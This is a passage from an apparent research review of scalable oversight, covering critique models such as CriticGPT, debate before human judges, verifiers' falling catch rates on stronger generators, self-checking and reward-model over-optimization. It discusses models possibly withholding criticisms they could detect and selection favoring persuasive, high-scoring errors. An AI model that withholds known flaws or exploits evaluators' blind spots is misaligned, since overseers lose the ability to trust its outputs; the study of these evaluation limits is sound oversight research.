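- **C (critique)** is the quality of the best of N answers according to the model's written critiques. The model criticizes each answer, people judge how valid and serious the criticism is, and the answer with the least serious valid criticism wins.

Saunders and colleagues mostly used two answers per question. Suppose a model's single answers are right 50% of the time (G), choosing between two answers by its private estimate raises this to 62% (D), and choosing by its critiques raises it to 57% (C). D is then 12 points above G, and C is 7 points above G. The 5-point difference between D and C is the part of the benefit of detection that is lost when choosing by critiques.

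Both ways of choosing generally beat a single answer, except on tasks that the models couldn't do at all. D was higher than C for summaries and logic puzzles, but lower for addition and a reading test. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques of their own summaries, even though people found fewer flaws in those summaries. But the difference between D and C on summaries stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest, so the models' ability to describe flaws didn't catch up with their ability to detect poor answers.

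A model might recognize a poor answer from its writing style without having identified any flaw, so a positive difference between D and C doesn't prove that the model is holding back a specific criticism. The measurement can also understate the difference, because people throw out invalid critiques before C is calculated but make no similar correction to D. This may contribute to the negative results.

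### CriticGPT and planted bugs

OpenAI applied the idea to code in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model from the GPT-4 family that McAleese and colleagues trained to find bugs. For most of the training data, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into code written by ChatGPT, then described the bug as a reviewer would. The contractor also checked that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, though this wasn't strictly required. The contractor then ranked several critiques of the code, and knowing about the bug made it easier to tell which ones had caught a real problem. McAleese and colleagues trained a reward model on these rankings and used it to train CriticGPT.

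For the human baseline, contractors with a median of five years' Python experience reviewed the code themselves. CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT both caught many more of the planted bugs than the reviewers did. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' shorter comments, but also to gaps in their knowledge and the difficulty of the bugs. They accept that some people could probably outperform the models.

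On naturally occurring errors, contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. This test favored people in one respect, because it included only errors a contractor had already noticed. But style also affects which critique people prefer, so this preference doesn't establish that CriticGPT catches more errors.

CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial complaints much more often than people did. The more problems a critique listed, the more likely it was to include both the real bug and a false one. When contractors edited CriticGPT's comments, their critiques were about as complete as CriticGPT's own but contained fewer false alarms. They often deleted comments, which can remove false alarms, but less often added any, which is how they would catch a bug that CriticGPT missed.

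The critic also helped people find errors in OpenAI's training data. McAleese and colleagues took answers that a contractor had rated "flawless" and had people recheck those in which the critic reported a problem. In 24% of cases, the reviewer agreed that the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, only 6% got a similarly low rating. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the first group included only answers the critic had flagged. Most of the flagged answers didn't involve code, so the critic was useful beyond the coding tasks it was trained on.

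### When people make the AI's verdict worse

People with AI help usually do better than people alone, but often no better than the AI alone. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) cites Vaccaro and colleagues' meta-analysis of 106 experiments, which found that people and AI working together did worse on average than whichever of them was better alone. When the AI was better than the people, the combination typically did worse than the AI.

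An influential 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues had a more hopeful result. They used a method called sandwiching, in which non-experts work with an AI model that knows more than they do, and researchers check the results against answers known to experts. The non-experts with AI help did better than either the model or the non-experts alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that, on factual questions, people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer correctly. They suggest that many participants succeeded by answering on their own when they knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't.

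That strategy can work without any ability to spot the model's mistakes. If the model is right 75% of the time, a person who knows the answers to a random 20% of the questions and uses the model's answers for the rest will score 80%. This advantage shrinks as models learn what people know, because fewer of the remaining mistakes are on questions that people can answer from memory.

Recchia and colleagues then ran their own experiment with harder questions on law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Each of 192 people answered four two-option questions, first alone and then after talking with an OpenAI model from 2023, and spent about seven minutes per question. The researchers told participants that the model was usually right, and chose the questions so that its original answer was right on three of the four. Participants scored 55% alone and 71% after the conversation,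 but they would have scored 75% by always accepting the model's original answer.

A simple formula shows what went wrong. Let $a$ be the AI's accuracy, $r$ the share of its mistakes that people correct, and $o$ the share of its correct answers that people wrongly overturn. The accuracy of people with AI help is

$$a(1-o) + (1-a)\,r,$$

which is higher than $a$ only if

$$\frac{r}{o} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

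To improve on an AI that is right 75% of the time, people have to correct its mistakes at more than three times the rate at which they overturn its correct answers. If the AI is right 95% of the time, the ratio has to be more than 19. In this experiment, people answered correctly in 72 of the 192 cases (37.5%) where the model's original answer was wrong. The published accuracy implies that they answered wrongly in about 100 of the 576 cases (about 18%) where it was right, so they corrected mistakes at only about twice the rate at which they overturned correct answers.

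Most of the 72 successes reflected some skill at checking. In 40 cases, people got the model to contradict itself or combined information from its answers to several questions. In another 20, the model simply switched to the right answer during the conversation.

Half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both options. They were more accurate than the other half when the model's original answer was wrong, but their overall score wasn't significantly better (73% versus 69%). Telling people about a possible bonus for good questioning made no significant difference. In another study by Recchia and colleagues, people researched GPT-4's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong.

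### Debate before human judges

In a debate, two AI models argue for opposite answers and a judge decides between them. Debate is meant to help a judge recognize a flaw they couldn't find alone, because an opponent points it out. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this on little-known developments in science and technology. They arranged for about half of the judges to start with a false belief about the topic. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then argued over a related claim, with three turns of up to 100 words each.

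Accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. In a control group, people questioned a single AI adviser that argued for an answer the researchers had assigned, whether right or wrong, and accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. The debate figures are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right at the start and 53 at the end. The rise is reasonable evidence that debate can correct false beliefs. But with so few people, 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing, and the difference between the groups' final scores could be due to chance. The debate group also started ten points lower, so it had more room to improve.

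People did better when the researchers combined their verdicts. After the debate, votes weighted by each person's confidence were right 65.3% of the time, compared with 45.8% before it. Discussing the debate with other people afterwards did not improve accuracy further. Across the debate and discussion groups, people who rated their confidence at least 85 out of 100 were right 75% of the time, but they made up only 28% of the sample.

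AI judges were much more accurate than people on these questions, even before reading a debate. Five proprietary models whose instructions contained no false beliefs were right 85% to 93% of the time. The comparison is somewhat unfair, because the researchers deliberately included many people with false beliefs. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but lowered that of the small model Gemma-3-4B from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4 also scored lower after debate, but the drop wasn't statistically significant.

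*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) also found that AI judges were more accurate than human judges. When judging contested claims about COVID-19 with the help of debate, people were right 70.1% of the time, and AI models instructed to imitate people with particular backgrounds and beliefs were right 78.5%. Carro and colleagues note that in earlier experiments, debate worked best when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. Without that advantage, debate didn't consistently beat having the judge answer directly.

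### Giving people the cases where the AI is unsure

People who are less accurate than an AI overall can still improve accuracy by judging only the cases where the AI is weak. Jain and colleagues ran their AI fact-checker 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence as the share of valid runs that gave the most common verdict. They then gave people the 280 sentences, about 15% of the set, on which its confidence was 62% or lower. The AI was right on 60.5% of these, and the majority verdict of unaided people was right on 71.3%.

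The gain in accuracy is the share of cases that go to people multiplied by how much more accurate they are than the AI on those cases. Here people took 14.6% of cases and were 10.8 points more accurate on them, which raised overall accuracy by 1.6 points, from 87.7% to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the cutoff that worked best on these same sentences, which may slightly overstate the gain, but a range of other cutoffs also beat the AI alone.

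Jain and colleagues then tested whether the AI could help people with the sentences it was unsure about. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict did better than unaided people when the AI was right but worse when it was wrong, so there was no significant overall gain. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people may simply defer to an AI that gives them a persuasive explanation, which is roughly what happened here. Showing people two opposing AI arguments, as in a short debate, neither helped nor hurt.

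Showing only search results and quotations from the sources worked better, raising individual accuracy on these sentences from 69.3% to 73.3%. People improved when the AI's hidden verdict was right and did no worse when it was wrong. By the formula above, people had to correct the AI's mistakes at more than 1.5 times the rate at which they overturned its correct verdicts. With the quotations, they were right on 64% of the sentences the AI got wrong and wrong on about 21% of those it got right, a ratio of about three.

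Using majority verdicts from people who had seen the quotations raised the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. Practice probably accounted for part of the two-point improvement over unaided people, because the unaided verdicts came from an earlier round. When Jain and colleagues repeated the experiment with more experienced workers, the system reached 90.3% without AI assistance. The quotations no longer helped significantly, and showing workers the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them less accurate than they were alone.

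## How error detection changes as generators and verifiers improve

A new model is usually better than its predecessor at both generating and verifying. Its errors may be harder to catch, but it may also catch more errors, so progress could widen or narrow the gap between evaluators and the models they evaluate. Experiments that strengthen the generator while keeping the verifier fixed give a fairly clear result, but the evidence is more mixed when both improve.

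### One verifier, stronger generators

In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) had 15 models check their own and one another's answers. The models were GPT-4o and 14 open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Each model answered each of 4,444 problems 64 times. The problems came from 12 benchmarks of mathematics, knowledge and natural-language reasoning, and all had known answers, which the verifiers didn't see. For each problem, a verifier read eight of a model's responses, half right and half wrong where possible. It reasoned in words about each response before judging it correct or incorrect.

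Weak generators fail on many easy problems, while strong ones fail mostly on hard ones. Zhou and colleagues separated the effect of the generator's strength from that of the problem's difficulty by comparing how often verifiers caught errors only on problems that every generator had got wrong at least once. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Nearly all the verifiers showed the same pattern in all three subject areas. They accepted most correct answers from every generator, and slightly more from the stronger ones.

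A drop of this size removes most of the benefit of checking. Suppose half of a generator's answers are right and the verifier accepts 95% of the right ones. Filtering then raises the share of right answers from 50% to 75% if the verifier catches 68% of the wrong ones, but only to 53% if it catches 17%.

The examples in the paper suggest a reason. A strong generator may overlook a case early on and then reason consistently from that mistake, so nothing later looks wrong. Weak generators tend to contradict themselves, which is easier to notice.

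Faulty answer keys may exaggerate the drop, because a larger share of a strong generator's apparent errors are actually correct answers. But this can hardly explain all of it. If Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of each generator's real errors and wrongly rejected 5% of correct answers, about 80% of Qwen3-32B's apparent errors would have to be correct to bring the measured detection rate down to 17%.

The main experiment used models that don't reason at length before they answer. When Zhou and colleagues repeated it with two Qwen3 verifiers in reasoning mode, these also caught a smaller share of the stronger generators' errors, but their rates fell from high to middling rather than to low. On Pandit and colleagues' olympiad proofs, Claude Sonnet 4 also did much worse on stronger generators' work, while GPT-5's catch rate stayed fairly steady. The size of the drop therefore also depends on the verifier.

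### Harder problems and better verifiers

The difficulty of a problem mainly affected the other rate, the acceptance of correct work. Zhou and colleagues measured difficulty by how often the 15 models solved a problem. As problems got harder, verifiers rejected more right answers, but their catch rates showed no consistent trend. One likely reason is that verifiers often solve the problem themselves and compare the results. On a hard problem the verifier's own answer is more likely to be wrong, so it rejects a right answer that differs from it. (The reasoning verifiers also caught fewer errors on harder problems.)

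Moving a benchmark to harder problems and stronger generators at the same time will therefore tend to lower both rates, for different reasons, so a fall in overall accuracy doesn't show that errors have become subtler.

Models that solved more problems were generally better verifiers, but the benefit varied with difficulty. On problems that the models solved 40% to 50% of the time, balanced accuracy rose steadily with the verifier's solving ability, with a correlation above 0.9. On mathematics problems that they solved 10% to 30% of the time, balanced accuracy rose a little and then levelled off at about 65%. On equally hard knowledge and reasoning problems, it hardly rose. On easy problems, verifiers with similarly high solving ability differed widely in how well they checked answers.

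Replacing a weak verifier with a better one also helped less when the generator was strong. Zhou and colleagues compared how well GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B filtered answers from several generators. With Qwen2.5-72B as the generator, neither verifier improved accuracy by more than about 10 points at any level of difficulty. Weaker generators gained more. On fairly easy mathematics problems, filtering by GPT-4o cut Gemma2-27B's lead over Gemma2-9B from 10.3 points to 2.5.

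Zhou and colleagues conclude that current verifiers are held back by an inherent limitation in how they work, not by their capacity. A comparison of Qwen2.5-7B with GPT-4o can't support a conclusion that broad, since o1-mini was already a much better verifier than GPT-4o on ProcessBench in 2024.

### Checking within and across model families

A verifier may also miss errors because it would have made them itself. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) tests this with 37 models on nine benchmarks, including Sudoku, competition mathematics and factual questions. The paper measures "verifier gain", the share of answers accepted by the verifier that are right minus the generator's accuracy. It averages the results in three settings: a model checks its own answers, those of other models in its family, or those of models from other families.

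Models gained least from checking their own answers and most from checking answers from other model families. More accurate models didn't gain more from self-checking, and they accepted a larger share of their own wrong answers. In the two Qwen families that Lu and colleagues examined, training for reasoning reduced the gain from self-checking and increased the gain from checking other families.

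Lu and colleagues attribute much of this to a bias towards answers that resemble the verifier's own. To test this, they measured how similar 12 smaller models' solutions were to one another. Across 108 pairs of models from different families, verifiers accepted more wrong answers and produced smaller gains when their own solutions were more similar to the generator's.

Generator strength could explain part of the same pattern. When the strongest model checks other families, it mostly sees answers from weaker models, whose errors are easier to catch than its own and whose accuracy has more room to improve. Models that produce similar solutions may also be similarly capable. A cleaner test would give the same wrong answers to two equally capable verifiers, only one of which belongs to the generator's family.

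Verifier gain can also overstate the benefit of resampling answers until the verifier accepts one. Suppose a model always solves half of the questions and never solves the rest. With a perfect verifier, every accepted answer is right, so the verifier gain is 50 points, but resampling never produces an additional right answer. Verifier gain is still useful for comparing pairs of models, because it predicted which pairs benefited more from resampling in experiments with up to ten attempts per question.

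### Choosing among a model's own answers

When a model checks its own answers, any improvement changes the generator and the verifier together. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had already cast doubt on self-checking in *SELF-[IN]CORRECT*, where they found that models weren't reliably better at choosing among their own answers than at producing them.

*The Self-Verification Cliff* (Arihant Jain, 2026) argues that the selection shortfall grows as generators improve. This shortfall is the gap between how often a model writes at least one right answer to a problem and how often it chooses a right one. Jain had GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini-3.5-flash write eight answers to each of 86 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers. GPT-5.4-mini wrote at least one right answer for 54.7% of the problems but chose a right one for only 41.9%, a shortfall of 12.8 points.

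Jain also reports how much of the available improvement, or headroom, each model recovered. If headroom means coverage minus the accuracy of a single answer, then

$$\text{selection shortfall} = \text{headroom} \times (1 - \text{recovered share}).$$

GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the possible gain from self-checking. This implies that about 35% of its single answers were right, so self-checking added roughly 7 of a possible 20 points. Gemini recovered 43% of its possible gain.

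The stronger generator had the larger shortfall in points, but it didn't necessarily recover a smaller share of its headroom. If Gemini was the stronger one, its verification looks better by share of headroom recovered but worse by points missed. With a headroom of 25 points, for example, it would have gained 11 and missed 14. If GPT-5.4-mini was the stronger one, its verification looks worse by both measures.

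Two models from different companies can't establish a trend. GPT-5.4-mini's shortfall comes from 11 problems, so its margin of error is about seven points. The shortfall also can't keep growing on a fixed set of problems, because a generator that is right 95% of the time can fall more than five points short only if its choices are worse than random picks.

Jain's test of outside verifiers is even smaller. Compared with self-selection, a stronger verifier from another family improved selection by 3.5 points (three problems), and a weaker one worsened it by 2.3 points (two problems). These results are consistent with the other evidence that a verifier should be at least as capable as the generator, but they add little to it.

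### Why self-checking can seem to improve

Song and colleagues found a more hopeful result when they measured relative gain, which is the gain from filtering as a share of the largest possible gain. In several families of base models, which haven't been trained as chatbots, the relative gain from self-checking rose with training compute. The absolute gain showed no clear trend.

In their experiments with Qwen-2 models on grade-school mathematics, the result depended on whether the generator or the verifier changed. The verifier scored each answer out of ten, and the researchers kept those with high scores. The table gives the gain in points and, in parentheses, the gain as a share of the generator's errors.

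| Generator | Accuracy before filtering | Gain when the 72B model checks | Gain when the generator checks itself |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2 0.5B | 26.2% | 21.6 (29%) | 0.6 (1%) |
| Qwen-2 1.5B | 48.8% | 15.1 (30%) | 2.8 (5%) |
| Qwen-2 7B | 76.4% | 5.3 (22%) | 2.0 (8%) |
| Qwen-2 72B | 81.7% | 2.3 (12%) | 2.3 (12%) |

(The shares come from the overall figures. Song and colleagues average the relative gain over individual questions, which gives 2%, 10%, 14% and 14% for self-checking.)

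The benefit of verification falls as the generator gets stronger if the 72B model remains the verifier, but the relative benefit rises when models check their own answers, because the verifier improves too. Both trends come from the same experiment, so they don't contradict each other.

The relative gain has a drawback, however, because it can rise even if verification doesn't improve. If a share $p$ of the answers to a question is right, and the verifier has an acceptance rate $a$ and an error catch rate $c$, the relative gain from filtering is

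$$\frac{p\,(a+c-1)}{p\,a+(1-p)(1-c)}.$$

For a verifier that is better than chance, the relative gain increases with $p$. With the same verifier ($a = 0.9$, $c = 0.5$), it is 17% when 26% of the answers are right and 40% when 82% are right.

This effect is too small to explain the whole rise in self-checking. If the two rates stay the same, raising accuracy from 26% to 82% can at most roughly triple the relative gain, but the share in the table grew about fourteenfold. The smallest model could barely check its work, so the larger ones were better verifiers.

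The same effect makes the fixed verifier's decline more striking, because its relative gain should have risen if it had caught the same share of errors. But some of the decline may come from questions the larger generator gets wrong every time, since filtering can't help when there is no right answer to keep. The catch rates measured by Zhou and colleagues avoid this problem, so they are stronger evidence that a fixed verifier misses more errors.

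Song and colleagues found, however, that the upward trend in relative gain disappeared in two of the three families of chat models they tested. They had focused on base models because later training can affect both generation and checking in ways that are hard to separate.

In a study by Lu and colleagues, phrases such as "wait" or "let me check" appeared in 96% of answers from Qwen3 reasoning models and 73% from DeepSeek reasoning models, compared with 1% to 2% from Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 models. Lu and colleagues suggest that models that already check their work while solving a problem gain less from another check afterwards. A small gain from self-checking may mean that the model corrected its easier mistakes before it answered. But the presence of these phrases doesn't show whether the checks were effective.

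### More samples and more checks

The amount of checking can matter as much as which model does it. In *Sample, Scrutinize and Scale*, Zhao, Awasthi and Gollapudi (2025) had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each one many times. For each check, the model rewrote the solution as a formal-looking proof and searched it for errors. When the best-scoring solutions had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs to find where they diverged.

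| Test | Single answer | Most common of 200 answers | Chosen by repeated self-checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15 problems) | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| MATH (500 problems) | 426 | 460 | 467 |
| LiveBench Math (200 problems) | 104 | 118 | 135 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140 problems) | 63 | 75 | 97 |

On one AIME problem, only one of the 200 solutions reached the right answer, 601, and it passed 98% of its checks. A majority vote would have chosen 1, the answer in 124 solutions, but none of those passed more than 36% of their checks. The highest-scoring solution with a wrong answer passed 76%.

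Repeating an unreliable check can make the choice between solutions reliable. Suppose a single check approves a right solution 70% of the time and a wrong one 40% of the time. After 50 independent checks, the right solution will have about 35 approvals and the wrong one about 20, and the right one will almost always have more. As with majority votes on proof steps, repetition doesn't help if the model is more likely to approve the wrong solution than the right one.

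Comparing solutions helped because their differences pointed to possible errors. On MATH, self-checking got 467 problems right with direct comparisons and 457 without them, while a majority vote got 460.

Zhao and colleagues also found that selection became more accurate as the number of solutions grew. They looked only at problems with at least one right answer among the samples, so the improvement didn't come simply from higher coverage. A larger pool contains more wrong solutions that could mislead the verifier, but it is also more likely to include a right solution that is clear and complete enough to recognize. The researchers expect stronger generators to help in the same way, because their right solutions should be easier to confirm.

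That expectation fits the slightly higher acceptance rates that Zhou and colleagues found for stronger generators, but it doesn't explain why those verifiers caught wrong solutions much less often. Zhao and colleagues kept the model the same, so their results show how much additional computation can recover, but not how the shortfall changes between models. Checking each of 200 solutions 50 times takes 10,000 checks per problem, not counting any direct comparisons.

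### Good generators are usually good judges

Liu, Liu and Cohan (2025), in *On Evaluating LLM Alignment by Evaluating LLMs as Judges*, compared models with one another instead of looking for a gap between generating and judging within each model. They ranked 15 models by the quality of their responses and again by how well they judged pairs of responses. GPT-4o's verdicts served as the reference for both rankings.

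The rank correlation was 0.97 on the difficult, often technical requests of Arena-Hard and 0.84 on the more open-ended requests of AlpacaEval. These figures exclude more than half of the pairs, because GPT-4o's verdict on them changed with the order of the responses. Including those pairs lowered the correlations to 0.79 and 0.74.

Error detection can increasingly lag behind generation even if the rank correlation between them is perfect. Suppose three models produce good responses 40%, 60% and 80% of the time, and catch 50%, 55% and 60% of the errors in a fixed set. The models rank in the same order on both measures, but from the weakest to the strongest, generation improves by 40 points and error detection by only 10.

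The correlation is also weaker among the strongest models. Liu and colleagues later scored 23 models as both generators and judges on Arena-Hard requests. Among the ten best generators, the rank correlation in the published scores is only about 0.46. Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked second of these ten as a generator and eighth as a judge, but it ranked first among all 23 judges when another Claude model supplied the verdicts treated as correct. The correlation may therefore partly reflect how closely a model's preferences match those of the model used to define quality. JudgeBench, which has factual labels, also found that better solvers tended to be better judges, but it tested only four models in both roles.

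### What training changes

Developers can train either generation or verification, so the two don't have to improve together. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* compares them directly in three small Qwen2.5 models. One copy of each model received rewards for solving mathematics problems, and another received them only for correctly judging its own solutions. Both rewards relied on an answer key. The judging examples contained equal numbers of right and wrong solutions, so the model couldn't do well by always giving the same verdict.

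The researchers then measured accuracy on six mathematics tests and on judging solutions written by a DeepSeek model.

| Model | Solving, after training to solve / to check | Checking, before training | Checking, after training to solve / to check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 20.2% / 21.7% | 45.6% | 46.0% / 62.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 28.5% / 29.5% | 59.8% | 55.2% / 65.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.9% / 38.4% | 64.5% | 68.8% / 69.5% |

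Training the models to check solutions made them about as good at solving problems as training them to solve did. It also shortened their solutions, by about three-quarters for the largest model. Training to solve barely changed the smallest model's checking and made the middle model's worse, but it improved the largest model's by 4.4 points, nearly as much as training to check did.

The claim that better generation doesn't bring better verification therefore rests mainly on results from the two smaller models. The smallest may also have improved too little at solving problems to show an effect on its checking, since training to solve raised its majority-vote accuracy on MATH only from 52.2% to 54.2%. The checking scores are also plain accuracies, so a model could gain or lose points just by approving solutions more or less often.

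Song and colleagues repeatedly trained models on answers the models had approved themselves. The gain from further self-checking fell almost to zero within two or three rounds, regardless of model size. The share of problems with at least one correct answer among many samples also fell, which suggests that the models had settled on some wrong answers they couldn't recognize as wrong. The gain from self-checking can therefore shrink because a generator has learned errors that its verifier misses.

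### Facts that a model recognizes before it can recall them

Davidson and colleagues taught eight open-weight models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a fictional disease, by training them on ordinary sentences. They tested whether the models could state each fact, accept a correct version and reject a false one. All the models learned to verify the facts before they could state them. This gap usually closed with more training, although one small Phi-4 model still had a gap at the end.

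When training continued on unrelated facts, the models lost the ability to state the original facts much faster than the ability to verify them, so a gap between the two abilities that had closed could open again.

GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 3 models showed a similar pattern on real facts. For sparsely documented facts, such as old lottery numbers, they could neither state nor verify the answer. As documentation increased, verification improved first, and generation caught up for the best-documented facts. Davidson and colleagues infer this pattern from differences between topics and years, because they couldn't control the companies' training data.

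If a newer model has seen more about a topic than an older one, its accuracy at verifying answers could pull ahead of its accuracy at generating them or lose its lead, depending on how familiar the topic was to the older model. For the same two models, a factual benchmark could therefore show this gap widening on obscure topics and narrowing on familiar ones.

Updating a model when facts change can make it a better generator but leave it unable to detect outdated answers. When Davidson and colleagues replaced an answer in the training sentences, the models began to state the new answer but still accepted the old one. An evaluator that accepts both has a balanced accuracy of 50% in telling them apart, because it accepts every current answer but catches none of the outdated ones.

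### Which trends remain

The best-supported trend is that a fixed verifier catches a smaller share of errors as generators get stronger. Zhou and colleagues found this trend in three subject areas while controlling for difficulty, and Song and colleagues' filtering results are consistent with it. A developer who upgrades the generator but keeps the old verifier should expect to miss a larger share of the remaining errors. The size of the drop varies, and GPT-5's steady results on olympiad proofs show that a strong enough verifier may hardly be affected within a limited range of generators.

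Stronger models are generally also better verifiers, especially of other models' work and on problems of medium difficulty. Developers can also improve a verifier by training it to check or by giving it more computation. Whether evaluators keep up therefore depends partly on how much training and computation developers give them, as well as on how difficult checking is.

Gains from verification also depend on the subject. Lu and colleagues found larger gains in mathematics and logic than in factual recall, where the verifier needs much the same knowledge as the generator. Song and colleagues also found near-zero gain on trivia questions. The early advantage that Davidson and colleagues observed doesn't contradict these results, because their models judged false answers supplied by the researchers instead of their own mistakes.

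Models that check themselves show no general trend towards a wider gap. In Song and colleagues' base models, the relative gain from self-checking rose while the absolute gain stayed roughly level. Self-checking added little in the newer reasoning models that Lu and colleagues tested, perhaps because the models had already checked their answers. Jain found a larger shortfall for the stronger generator, but compared only two models.

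These experiments show that an unchanged evaluator falls behind as generators improve, but not whether the best evaluators are falling behind. None of them follows the best available verifier and generator through several releases.

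## What missed errors do when outputs are selected for approval

Low catch rates on benchmarks matter mostly because of what they might lead to. Evaluators that miss more and more errors could leave developers with models that are good at winning approval and not at being right. The argument has four premises:

1. Evaluators miss a larger share of errors when the generator is stronger.
2. The errors they miss pass as approved work.
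3. Selection and training favor whatever the evaluator approves.
4. No later check removes the errors.

### Stronger generators and fixed cutoffs

Zhou and colleagues' catch rates support the first premise for language models as verifiers, and ordinary software tests show the same pattern. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) compared 17 models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and used a much larger set of tests to find wrong programs that the original tests had passed. The original tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs written by Vicuna-7B, an early small model, and 31% of those written by GPT-4o.

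For evaluators that give scores, however, the problem may be an outdated cutoff. With a fixed cutoff, 16 of 19 reward models passed more of Llama-3.1-70B's wrong mathematics answers than of the 8B version's. When Iyengar reset the cutoff for each generator so that 90% of its right answers passed, only nine of the 19 passed more of the larger model's wrong answers, which is what chance would produce. The larger model's answers had scored higher whether they were right or wrong.

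A developer can fix this problem by using a small labeled sample from each new generator to adjust the cutoff. But the fix doesn't apply to pass-or-fail tests, which have no cutoff, and the comparison covers only two generators from one family. The problem also can't explain much of the drop that Zhou and colleagues found, because their verifiers accepted only slightly more of the stronger generators' correct answers.

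### Cleaner output from a worse evaluator

An evaluator can approve only the errors that a generator makes, and stronger generators make fewer. As in the earlier formula for filtering, let $p$ be the generator's accuracy, $a$ the acceptance rate and $c$ the catch rate. A share $pa$ of all outputs is right and approved, and a share $(1-p)(1-c)$ is wrong and approved. The share of approved outputs that are wrong is therefore

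$$\frac{(1-p)(1-c)}{p\,a + (1-p)(1-c)}.$$

Suppose an evaluator always approves 95% of right outputs, but the share of wrong outputs it catches falls from 80% to 30% as the generator's accuracy rises from 50% to 90%. Out of 1,000 outputs, it at first approves 475 right ones and 100 wrong ones, so 17.4% of the approved work is wrong. Later it approves 855 right ones and 70 wrong ones, so 7.6% is wrong. Users would see fewer errors even though the evaluator would do much worse on a benchmark. Even if it caught none of the more accurate generator's errors, only 10.5% of the approved work would be wrong.

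The ratio of wrong to right outputs among the approved ones is

$$\frac{1-p}{p} \cdot \frac{1-c}{a}.$$

In the example, the first factor falls ninefold while the share of errors missed rises only 3.5-fold, so a smaller share of approved work contains errors.

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) found a similar pattern in real programs. Among programs that passed the original HumanEval tests, those from weaker models were wrong more often. The tests could still have missed a larger share of the stronger models' errors. Suppose a weak model is right on 10% of attempts and a strong one on 85%. If the tests miss 1.5% of the weak model's errors and 31% of the strong model's, about 12% of the weak model's passing programs will be wrong, compared with only 5% of the strong model's.

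But developers may give a better generator more work, and three times as many outputs would raise the number of approved errors from 100 to 210. They may also give it harder work, and if its accuracy falls back to 50% while the catch rate stays at 30%, 42% of the approved outputs are wrong. The calculation also assumes that errors are ordinary slips, which reach users in proportion to how often the generator makes them and the evaluator misses them. Selecting the highest-scoring outputs changes that proportion.

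### Rare errors that score highly

Suppose a generator writes a correct answer 90% of the time, an ordinary error 9% of the time and a persuasive error 1% of the time. The evaluator gives correct answers 8 points, ordinary errors 3 and persuasive errors 9. The table shows what a user sees after best-of-N selection.

| Answers drawn (N) | Right answer | Ordinary slip | Rare error |
|---|---|---|---|
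| 1 | 90.0% | 9.0% | 1.0% |
| 2 | 97.2% | 0.8% | 2.0% |
| 16 | 85.1% | 0.0% | 14.9% |
| 64 | 52.6% | 0.0% | 47.4% |
| 256 | 7.6% | 0.0% | 92.4% |

The evaluator picks an answer with the rare error whenever at least one of the $N$ answers contains it, which happens with probability $1 - 0.99^N$. Selection almost eliminates ordinary slips but makes the rare error the usual result. On a benchmark built from this generator's answers, the evaluator would still rank 90% of the pairs correctly, because nine out of ten errors are slips.

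The damage comes from always choosing the top-scoring answer. If the developer instead picked at random among all answers with at least 5 points, only 1.1% of the chosen answers would be wrong, however many the generator wrote. Iyengar proves more generally that, with random choice among accepted answers, accuracy rises towards the share of accepted answers that are right as the generator writes more answers. If the developer always takes the top score, accuracy moves towards the share of right answers among those with the highest possible score. That share may be higher or lower, and in the example it is zero.

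Accuracy also has a limit when the first answer that passes is accepted. Stroebl and colleagues had models write programs until one passed the original tests. A wrong program that passes ends the search, so accuracy can't exceed the share of passing programs that are right. For many weaker models, this limit was below GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. One faulty program was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list, but it also turned decimals into whole numbers. It passed because the tests contained only whole numbers.

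Extra attempts can also do harm. Models solve easy problems early, so later attempts go mostly to hard ones, where a passing program is more likely to be wrong. When the penalty for a wrong program was four times the reward for a right one, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models tested.

*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) found that accuracy on grade-school mathematics rose and then fell as N increased. Its remedy, a more pessimistic way of scoring answers, kept accuracy rising.

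### Over-optimizing a reward model

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall systematically in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive, so they used a "gold" reward model with six billion parameters in place of human preferences. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then used these to train GPT-3 models or select from their outputs. The smaller reward models' scores kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. They call this over-optimization.

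For best-of-N selection, they found that the gold score follows

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\ln N - \frac{N-1}{N}}.$$

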